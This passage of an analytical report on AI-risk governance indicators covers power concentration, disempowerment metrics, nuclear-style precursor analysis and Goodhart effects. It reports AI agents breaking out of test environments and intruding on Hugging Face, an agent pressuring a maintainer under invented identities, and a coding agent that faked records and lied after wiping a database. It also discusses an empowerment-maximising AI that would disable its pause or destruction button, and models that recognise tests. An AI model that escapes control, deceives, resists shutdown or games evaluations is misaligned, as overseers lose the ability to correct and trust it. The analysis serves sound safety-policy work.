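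The argument against spreading power among more holders is that rivals push each other into taking risks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and states that keep strict human oversight will lose out to competitors that hand control to faster AI systems. Having more competitors could add to that pressure, and it also gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system. If each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with five holders and 39% with 50.

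To illustrate the effect on a ceiling with invented numbers, suppose n holders of equal power face yearly risks of 4%/n from takeover and 0.25% × n from racing and misuse.

| Equal holders | HHI | Takeover risk | Racing and misuse risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4% | 0.25% | 4.25% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 625 | 0.25% | 4% | 4.25% |

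An HHI ceiling of 2,500 rules out the monopoly but allows 16 holders, which is just as dangerous. A planner who used strict ordering on the HHI would keep adding holders, and each one after the fourth would increase the risk. In this model, the limit should be a band from 1,250 to 5,000, which keeps the total risk at or below 2.5%.

But nobody knows the real numbers. Someone who thought the takeover risk was four times higher would want eight holders instead of four. If the world had six, these two people would disagree about whether it needed more or fewer, so the HHI lacks the clear direction that an indicator should have.

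A one-sided ceiling is easier to defend when it covers a single route to disaster. A regulator could cap the share of compute that any one organisation controls, to prevent a takeover, and separately cap the number of organisations with access to the most dangerous systems, to prevent misuse. But the two caps can conflict. If no organisation may hold more than 10% of the compute used for dangerous systems, at least ten organisations must have access to them, so no allocation could also meet a cap of five. A regulator would do better to check that both caps can be met together before giving them priority over welfare.

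### When everyone's influence shrinks together

The HHI depends only on shares, so it would still be 3,000 if each of the four firms in the first example handed 90% of its decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change, which they call gradual disempowerment.

They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

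AI could remove the second reason. If it did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less money to influence the economy with. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less to fear from its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction.

Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to every household, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the government for income when it no longer depends on them. Household income would still look healthy, so it would not reveal this change.

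For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring several areas at once. The last column of the table lists some ways the results could be misleading.

| Area | Proposed measures | A possible false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, counted separately; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; unsupervised spending by AI systems | Labour's share falls, but people keep their influence as owners of the companies |
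| Culture | The share of popular content that people mostly create; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | People put their names on work that AI wrote |
| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether voting still changes outcomes | Laws get longer for reasons that have nothing to do with AI |

GDP isn't on the list, and it shouldn't be, because it can keep growing while people's share of economic decisions falls towards zero.

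Labour's share of GDP is easy to track, but it may be a late signal, because it falls after companies have replaced their workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, before it does so. Enrolment in professional training might therefore be an earlier signal, though a noisy one.

None of these measures has a set limit. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that replaces their judgement. A chief executive who follows an AI system's advice 95% of the time might be getting excellent advice or might no longer be making the decisions.

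### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues offer a way to examine cases like that one. They argue that a person, an organisation or humanity as a whole has to meet four requirements to be in control:

1. It can set goals, and change them later.
2. It has a working control loop, which means that it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and act.
3. It has enough variety in its responses to cope with whatever gets in the way.
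4. The parts it relies on have goals that fit its own and don't clash with each other.

If a city uses an AI system to run its water supply, the council must be able to decide that full reservoirs matter more than low bills, and to change its mind after an election. It needs accurate water levels, a way to reach a decision, and valves that respond. It needs different responses for a drought, a burst main and a poisoned reservoir. If it is trying to save water, it shouldn't pay its contractor by the litre, because that rewards the contractor for supplying more.

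All four requirements are necessary, so strength in one doesn't make up for the absence of another. A council that scored 100% on three and zero on the fourth would average 75% but have no control. A limit should therefore apply to the lowest score.

The requirements also help distinguish a serious loss from an irrecoverable one. If the council's sensors fail, the council can make replacing them a goal. But if it can no longer set or change goals for the water supply, it can't start the repair itself, and recovery depends on a higher level of government that can still set or change them. Chin and colleagues also count lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail, so a society whose measures of influence arrive too late has already lost part of its control loop.

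The framework lacks a scale. Somebody would have to turn each requirement into a test, such as ordering the AI system to change its priorities and timing how long the change takes.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a form of disempowerment directly in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values.

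To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings mostly describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows a user's values or what they did afterwards. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

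| Type | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements left to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions left to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

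The rates seem to be rising. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the models changed and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Those who had come to believe something false also seemed pleased, but those who had acted on the AI's words and regretted it did not. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard against disempowerment. When tested, a model of the kind companies use to score an assistant's answers during training neither rewarded nor penalized disempowering answers much.

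The exact rates are uncertain. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that can't rule out such an error rate. The count of conversations with signs of actual harm is probably too low, since most people who regret something won't return to tell the AI. The study also covers only one product, made by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors worked.

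For a governance objective, the bigger limitation is how Sharma and colleagues define empowerment. In their sense, people are empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it, which they say even a prisoner can do. A whole population could be empowered in this sense and still have no influence over its government or economy. The researchers do suggest a connection to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts the values those teams act on, important work will drift away from what people want.

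### Counting choices in bits

Some researchers have tried to define influence mathematically, so that an AI system could calculate it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the channel capacity between someone's actions and what happens next:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the resulting state of the world, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how many bits of information the result gives about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Someone with two buttons that each open a different door has 1 bit of empowerment, and someone with eight buttons that each open a different door has 3 bits. If every button opens the same door, they have 0 bits.

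This definition takes no account of whether people can use their options. A person with 1,024 unlabelled buttons has 10 bits, even if they can never find the one they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. They measure a person's power in state s as:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum is over every goal g that the person might have, and V is the probability that they would reach it if they tried. V accounts for their mistakes and limited knowledge, and for what other people and the AI system do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. An AI system can calculate W without information about what anyone wants, which is an advantage because people change their minds.

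Here is a small case. Someone can choose between two certain outcomes, so V is 1 for both:

W = log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit

Now suppose they choose between two coin tosses instead, and each coin has two outcomes that the other doesn't. They can reach any of the four outcomes with a probability of one half:

W = log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits

The older measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always reveals which option the person picked. Heitzig and Potham think the person with the certain outcomes has more power, which seems right.

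But a score of zero seems too low for the coin tosses, because someone with no choice at all, facing a single certain outcome, also gets log₂(1²) = 0 bits. A planner using this measure would count no loss in replacing real but unreliable influence with a perfectly predictable life in which people decided nothing. A smaller ζ would reduce this problem but also give less weight to reliability.

### Adding up everyone's power

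The successor paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a similar measure from a list of axioms. It discounts goals that take longer to reach, and then combines each person's power, I, into a total:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is now over people, and ξ controls how much extra weight the total gives to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one of them loses that bit, the total falls below 0 and stays there however much power the other gains.

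The protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people, large enough gains for two of them outweigh the loss of the third person's last bit. In general, gains for k other people who started with 1 bit each can't compensate for that loss when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains for eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The measure therefore works like a penalty unless its designer picks an extreme ξ, and a lexical constraint would have to come from outside the measure.

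Heitzig and Potham briefly consider using their long-term measure as a constraint, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. They warn that there may be no policy that satisfies this constraint. Most of their work concerns an AI system that tries, within limits, to increase the measure.

### What the measure rewards

Much of the predicted behaviour is attractive. The AI system would offer people a manageable number of options, make binding promises about how it will respond to them, and usually follow social norms. It would also ask people to confirm important orders. In one example, someone makes a mistake 10% of the time and counts each step of delay as a 1% loss. Their score for getting what they want is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. Asking for a second would lower the score very slightly, so the system asks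 once.

The 2025 paper also simulates a robot and a person on a small grid, where a locked door stands between the person and their goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and aims only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is a nice demonstration, but the setting is very simple. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

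Heitzig and Potham acknowledge unwanted incentives for the AI system. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

In the 2026 paper's model, the system normally keeps a pause button working, unless people are too likely to pause or destroy the system, or its help adds too much to their power. This added power is y − x, where y is a person's power with the system's help and x is their power without it. So the more people rely on the system, the more reason it has to stop them from pausing it. This is the opposite of what preventing an irrecoverable loss of control requires, because a working pause button matters most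 when people depend heavily on the system.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that they are bad. This is less reassuring because the formula isn't known to be right. As a partial fix, they suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will later malfunction or turn against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too heavily.

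### Telling whether a loss is permanent

Most of these measures describe a single point in time and don't show whether a change can be reversed. An HHI of 5,400 is the same whether a court could break up the merged company next year or nobody could ever challenge it. Labour's share of GDP doesn't show whether people could go back to work, and a single conversation can't show whether somebody will recover their own judgement.

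Stead and Hobbs list conditions that could make a concentration of power permanent. Rulers might no longer need allies or other people's labour. Their lead in AI might keep growing until no rival could catch up. The values built into AI systems might outlast the people who chose them, or society might become unable to function without those systems. A regulator could watch for each of these conditions as a reason to expect permanence, but none of them measures it.

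Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure adds up disempowerment over the future, giving later years less weight. With illustrative settings (a discount of 1% per year and the other parameters at 1), losing one bit of power for ten years adds 4.8 to the total, and losing it forever adds 50. Oddly, because of the discount, a permanent loss that starts in about 234 years adds the same amount as a ten-year loss that starts today.

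The score also depends entirely on the AI system's forecast of what people will be able to do later, which it makes using a model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that this model could be inaccurate in convenient ways, which they call "wishful thinking". If the model wrongly predicts that people could take back control in ten years, the system will score a permanent loss as a temporary one.

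Without a forecast, people can still gather some evidence about whether a loss of control is recoverable by trying to take control back. If a city runs its water supply for a month without its AI system, it has shown that this loss was recoverable, at least for now. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, because another method might work. A cautious regulator could treat every loss as permanent until somebody had reversed it, but that rule would also count against a lot of ordinary progress, since no modern city could show that it can manage without electricity.

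## Incidents and near misses as indicators

Serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core is so rare that counting past cases reveals little about this year's risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore studies accident precursors, events that stop partway to such damage. It started its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). AI near misses could be useful for the same reason, since many may happen before any existential outcome does.

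### How a near miss gets a number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives each event a conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators report unusual events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For each event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst enters the equipment failures into a computer model of that plant. The model contains fault trees, which are diagrams of the smaller failures that would disable each safety system. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the remaining routes to core damage.

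Suppose a plant has lost its outside power. On one route to core damage, both emergency generators fail (1%), the backup pumps fail too (5%), and nobody restores power in time (50%). With these invented figures, the route contributes:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025

An event is a precursor if the total is at least 1 in a million, although the cut-off is higher for some reactor shutdowns. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor. At 1 in 1,000 it is "significant", and the NRC includes it in its reports to Congress.

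On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down and two diesel generators took over. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators had to bypass the strainer. They reconnected the safety systems to outside power about 25 hours after losing it, and the core was unharmed.

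The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. A single sequence accounted for about 35% of this, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. Without the plant's extra emergency equipment, such as portable pumps, the probability would have been about ten times higher.

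These figures involve a lot of judgement. Analysts had little data on the portable equipment, so they assumed it was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives the preliminary estimate as 1 in 1,000, which is the cut-off for a significant precursor.

Adding up the conditional probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect. For example, ten events in ten years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The plant models make this estimate more precise than one based on the accident record alone, since ten accident-free years could only show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was below 26%.

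### What is missing for AI

Engineers know what a nuclear plant contains, how its parts connect, and roughly how often each part fails. Plants also change slowly, and *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) found no new kinds of component failure. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months and can't list all the ways a model might fail. Unlike a plant component, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

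In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents left their test environment and entered another company's systems. To cause an irrecoverable loss of control, they might also have had to keep running outside OpenAI's control, defeat everyone's attempts to remove them, and gain lasting power over things people depend on.

Nobody has the data to tell whether each of these three steps has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, given the ones before it. At 10% each, the conditional probability would be 1 in 1,000, high enough for the incident to count as a significant precursor by nuclear standards, while at 0.1% each it would be 1 in a billion, far too low to count as a precursor at all.

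### Texas City

Without conditional probabilities, a drop in small incidents can be badly misleading about the risk of a large one, as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that this rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment. Measures that prevent falls, such as handrails and better boots, don't prevent workers from overfilling a tower. A better warning was that the same stack had released flammable material at least eight times in the previous decade or so.

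A count of AI incidents could mislead in the same way. A company could halve the number of wrong answers its chatbot gives without making its agents any less likely to break out of a test. The OECD's incident monitor separates incidents, where AI has caused harm, from hazards, where it could have. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) classes the attack as an incident because it harmed property. This distinction helps track harm, but it doesn't measure how close an event came to something much worse.

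Even a count of the right kind of event can be a poor measure of risk. US nuclear plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and Hunter attributes about 65% of the total risk to just two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm. Preventing those two would have cut the count by only 3%, while preventing half of the other 72 would have cut it by 49% but reduced the risk by only about 17%.

### Seven indicators and six levels

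The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has the most developed warning scale for loss of control, which sorts incidents by what AI systems did and where they did it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven behaviours to watch for:

- **Scheming** is secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to follow the right ones.
- **Manipulation** is exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, sometimes together with other AI systems.
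- **Deception** is giving people false beliefs, by misstating facts or leaving them out.
- **Self-preservation** is avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition** is obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the system may have.
- **Goal misgeneralisation** is competently pursuing a goal that looked right in training but is wrong in a new situation.
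- **Model and behaviour drift** is a gradual loss of safe behaviour over time.

The scale has six levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No such behaviour anywhere |
| 1, low | The behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more behaviours in the same system or context; or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
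| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on which level the world had reached. Six months later, IST rated three new groups of incidents.

### The 2026 incidents

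In all three groups, AI agents acted against real organisations or people during tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) summarises what the organisations involved disclosed.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. While working on an internal OpenAI hacking challenge, the models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

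In late July, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, software that Claude had published ran on 15 systems belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Claude had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged.

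On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own hacking tests. IST counts 17 such actions, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and deliberately switched off the companies' misuse filters. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

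The rate in Anthropic's review was about one run in 23,500. This is low, but a company that runs a million similar tests with the same mistake would expect about 43 such runs.

### Which level do they reach?

The Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents Level 2, reasoning that they had moved beyond the test environment and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But its February criteria could justify any rating from Level 1 to Level 4.

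Level 1 seems too generous a rating, because the agents reached real organisations. The argument for it is that every agent was taking part in an evaluation, so nothing went wrong in ordinary use.

Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern, two behaviours in the same system, or signs of growing sophistication. IST identified two behaviours in the Hugging Face case, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI said that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, which suggests growing sophistication.

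Level 4 is possible because IST found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the worst AISI case. The published criteria join some conditions with "and/or" and others with semicolons, so it is unclear whether three behaviours are enough or whether the incidents must also be widespread and harmful.

Ritika Verma, one of the framework's designers, offered a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). People can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may be losing that ability at Level 4. Level 3 fits best because people contained or stopped the worst incidents, and OT-ISAC, a group that shares information on threats to industrial systems, reported no confirmed disruption of operations in the Hugging Face case.

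The scale isn't ready to trigger a binding limit if informed people can assign different levels to the same incidents. A law that halted the release of new models at Level 3 would have applied in August under this reading but not under IST's. The scale also doesn't specify a time period, so it is unclear whether a year with few incidents would lower the level.

### Higher risk, or a reason to act

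An incident can be evidence that the danger is greater than people thought. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the AI policy think tank IAPS calls the attack a clear warning shot and expects capable models and weak controls to lead to more significant incidents.

An incident can also lower the risk by making people act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes how, after the Duane Arnold storm, staff estimated the effect of a similar event at eight other plants. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July attack the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its computing clusters and improved its alerts. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and several state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

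Forecasters have also disagreed about which effect would be larger. If an incident raises a regulator's estimate from 5% to about 14%, as in the earlier example, the response has to cut the risk by more than 63% to bring the estimate back below 5%.

How much the estimate should rise also depends on what the regulator already knew. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new. If so, a well-informed regulator learned little about the danger from it, and the main change was that more people were paying attention.

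IST found that all the incidents involved disabled safety filters, a route to the internet and no real-time monitoring. Correcting these causes would make tests much safer, but it wouldn't change the models' tendency to go beyond their instructions. A regulator should give more credit for a fix that removes that tendency than for one that blocks one way of acting on it.

### Disasters without a warning

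A near miss happens when something fails partway, so the most capable AI systems may produce very few of them. Suppose a system keeps trying to escape human control, each attempt is independent, and people notice every failure. If it fails 99% of the time, people will see an average of 99 failures before the first success. If it fails half the time, the average is one. If it fails only 5% of the time, there is a 95% chance that the first attempt succeeds without any warning.

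The number of incidents could therefore rise and then fall as systems become more capable. Weak systems give up early, as OpenAI's older models did. Stronger ones get far enough to cause an incident, and very strong ones may rarely fail. A regulator could mistake the eventual fall in incidents for an improvement in safety.

AI systems can also hide what they have done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the coding agent that wiped a production database then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The case is on record because people uncovered the deception, and a more convincing one might have gone unrecorded.

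Passive loss of control may produce no incidents to report, such as a break-in, a false statement or a disabled shutdown script.

### Incidents that nobody reports

An incident count also depends on people reporting what they find. Suppose AI companies have 100 serious incidents in a year and report half of them. The next year they have 200 and report a fifth. The public count falls from 50 to 40 while the true number doubles.

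Companies can have a financial reason not to report incidents. If reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will expose it, silence is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $500 million. At the same 10% chance, the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would, on its own, make reporting worthwhile only if reporting cost less than $100,000. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the cost of exposure, but it is hard to predict.

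Some incidents go unreported because nobody has looked for them. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company disclosed it only in late July, after reviewing its old test runs. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, partly with AI-based defences. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that similar intrusions could have done more damage to organisations with weaker defences, and notes that it is still unclear how many organisations were affected.

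Nuclear regulators don't rely entirely on operators to report incidents. Of the ten precursors that Hunter lists for 2024, eight came from inspection findings, and the operator had not filed an event report on one of those eight. AI regulators would also need a second source, such as inspectors or reports from victims, to estimate how many incidents companies leave out. For example, suppose companies report 40 incidents, inspectors independently find 20, and ten appear on both lists. Companies then reported half of the incidents that inspectors found, and if they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 80. This estimate would be too low if inspectors tended to find the same obvious incidents that companies report. Neither list would include an incident that an AI system had hidden from everyone.

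## What an optimiser does to an indicator that binds it

A company that keeps quiet about an incident does so because a higher incident count would lose it money. Any limit on an indicator creates a similar penalty, which gives somebody a reason to change the reading. The form of the constraint determines how strong that reason is and whether it ever goes away.

### What a lower reading is worth

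Under a ceiling on risk, the best policy is usually at the limit or just below it. If riskier policies yield more welfare, an optimiser gains nothing by taking less risk than the ceiling allows.

Take policies A, B and C again, with yearly risks of 50, 90 and 200 in a million and welfare of 100, 150 and 400. With a ceiling of 100 in a million, the best honest choice is B. If somebody can make C read 100 without changing its real risk, C becomes the best policy that appears to comply, and welfare rises from 150 to 400. Faking is therefore worth 250 units:

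value of faking = best welfare that appears to comply − best welfare that really complies

The value is finite, so a penalty can outweigh it. If auditors catch one fake in ten, a penalty above 2,500 units removes the incentive to fake. The optimiser also gains nothing by making C read 99 instead of 100.

Under strict ordering, the option with the lower reading always wins, so there is always a reward for lowering a reading further. Making B read 49 puts it ahead of A, and making C read 48 puts it ahead of both. Fines don't deter a planner that itself follows strict ordering, because a fine only reduces welfare, and welfare only breaks ties. Such a planner would spend the whole health budget to lower a reading from 48 to 47.9.

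Strict ordering also lets measurement noise determine which policy is chosen. Suppose two policies have true risks of 50 and 51 in a million, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The riskier policy then has a 44% chance of getting the lower reading and so being chosen, however much the two policies differ in welfare.

### The shadow price

Economists measure the pressure on a limit by its shadow price, which is the welfare an optimiser would gain if the limit were slightly looser. If W*(t) is the best welfare available when the indicator may not exceed t, the shadow price is:

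λ = dW*/dt

Suppose the best welfare achievable under a risk limit of t millionths is W*(t) = 15√t. At a limit of 100, the best welfare is 150 and the shadow price is 0.75, so permitting one more millionth of risk adds about 0.75 units of welfare. A reading that is one millionth too low is worth the same, because it permits the same extra risk. If the best policy's risk is well below the limit, the shadow price is zero and nobody has a reason to tamper with the indicator.

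Tightening the limit raises the shadow price. At a limit of 25, welfare falls to 75 and the shadow price doubles to 1.5. The shadow price also rises when technology improves, even if the limit stays the same. If better AI doubles the welfare available at every level of risk, the shadow price at a limit of 100 rises from 0.75 to 1.5. A higher shadow price puts more pressure on the indicator, so an indicator that has held up until now may fail later.

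A ceiling and a risk penalty differ mainly in what happens when AI improves. Here, a penalty of 0.75 units per millionth of risk would lead to the same policy as the ceiling, with risk at 100 millionths. If AI then improves, the optimiser takes more risk under the penalty, because the penalty stays at 0.75. Under the ceiling, measured risk stays at 100 millionths, and the penalty needed to hold it there rises.

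With several limits, each indicator has its own shadow price, and a regulator can use these prices to judge where to expect cheating. An optimiser willing to cheat will start with the indicator where faking a unit gains the most welfare relative to the effort.

If no policy complies, the shadow price is undefined and the fallback determines the incentives. Suppose the ceiling is 30, so that A, B and C all exceed it. If the fallback is to choose the policy with the lowest risk, the ceiling becomes a strict ordering, which rewards lower readings without limit. Accurate readings then lead to A, and making C read 30 is worth 300 units. If the fallback is a complete halt that yields no welfare, making C read 30 is worth 400. A harsher fallback may well be right for an existential outcome, but it increases the reward for appearing to comply, so the regulator needs better measurement.

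### Four ways to lose the link

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. In their basic model, a regulator permits every state of the world in which a measure passes some threshold, so the model describes limits as well as targets.

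Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for a good reading also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model that would all score 50% on a perfect hacking test, but the actual test adds a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 37% or 38%. If the company submits that version, the model will look much weaker to the regulator than it is, even though nobody has lied. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that choosing the option with the best estimate favours options whose value the estimate overstates.

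Better measurement reduces the effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids it. A regulator who knows the size of the errors and the number of versions can still correct for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form that seems easiest to beat.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the world into a range where the usual relationship between an indicator and what it is meant to track no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a hurricane. Incident counts could fail in the same way, since a very capable AI system may cause few incidents only because its attempts to escape control succeed. A limit of five incidents a year would permit that system as well as a safe one. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

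The planner's model may also oversimplify a relationship that is the same everywhere. In the earlier example with several holders of power, a planner who had seen the risk fall as the number of holders rose from one to four might fit a straight line and expect the risk to keep falling as the number rose further.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on the indicator and breaks its connection with the outcome. Oversight coverage is vulnerable to this. Suppose software teams that review more of their changes also let through fewer faults, because having enough time causes both. A planner sees the pattern and requires every team to review every change. A team with 40 hours a week for reviews used to review 100 of its 200 changes for 24 minutes each. It now reviews all 200 for 12 minutes each, so each review is probably worse. Every team's review rate is now 100%, so the rate no longer distinguishes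 careful teams from rushed ones.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a law caps each company's ownership of the world's compute at 25%, and one company owns 30%. It sells a sixth of its chips to investors and rents them back. Its share falls to 25%, but it still uses all the same chips. Manheim and Garrabrant call this sort of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

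They also describe a less obvious version, in which the second party acts before the regulator measures anything. A company might be choosing which models to develop, some of which are better than others at recognising tests. That skill is normally worth nothing to the company. But if the regulator will approve only models with low danger scores, models that recognise tests are more likely to be approved. The company can favour profitable models that have the skill, and the regulator's test will then select further for it.

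A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one isn't what Goodhart was talking about. Both criticisms are fair about terminology, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms. Distinguishing adversarial from regressional failures is still useful to a regulator because the remedies differ. Repeating a test averages out noise, but it doesn't help if the model recognises the test every time.

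### How much noise gets through a limit

A simple model shows how badly a limit can perform even when nobody falsifies the readings. Let R be a policy's true risk, normally distributed across policies with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Lower values are safer, and the limit on true risk is −1. The regulator sees only a reading, I = R + e, where the error e is independent of R and also normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

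The obvious rule is to require a reading of −1 or lower. But half of the variation in readings is error, so the best estimate of the true risk of a policy that reads exactly −1 is only −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The probability that it breaches the true limit is:

P(R > −1 | I = −1) = P(Z > −0.71) ≈ 76%

Z is a standard normal variable. The reading would have to be about −4.3 to bring the probability down to 5%, and only about one policy in 900 has a reading that low.

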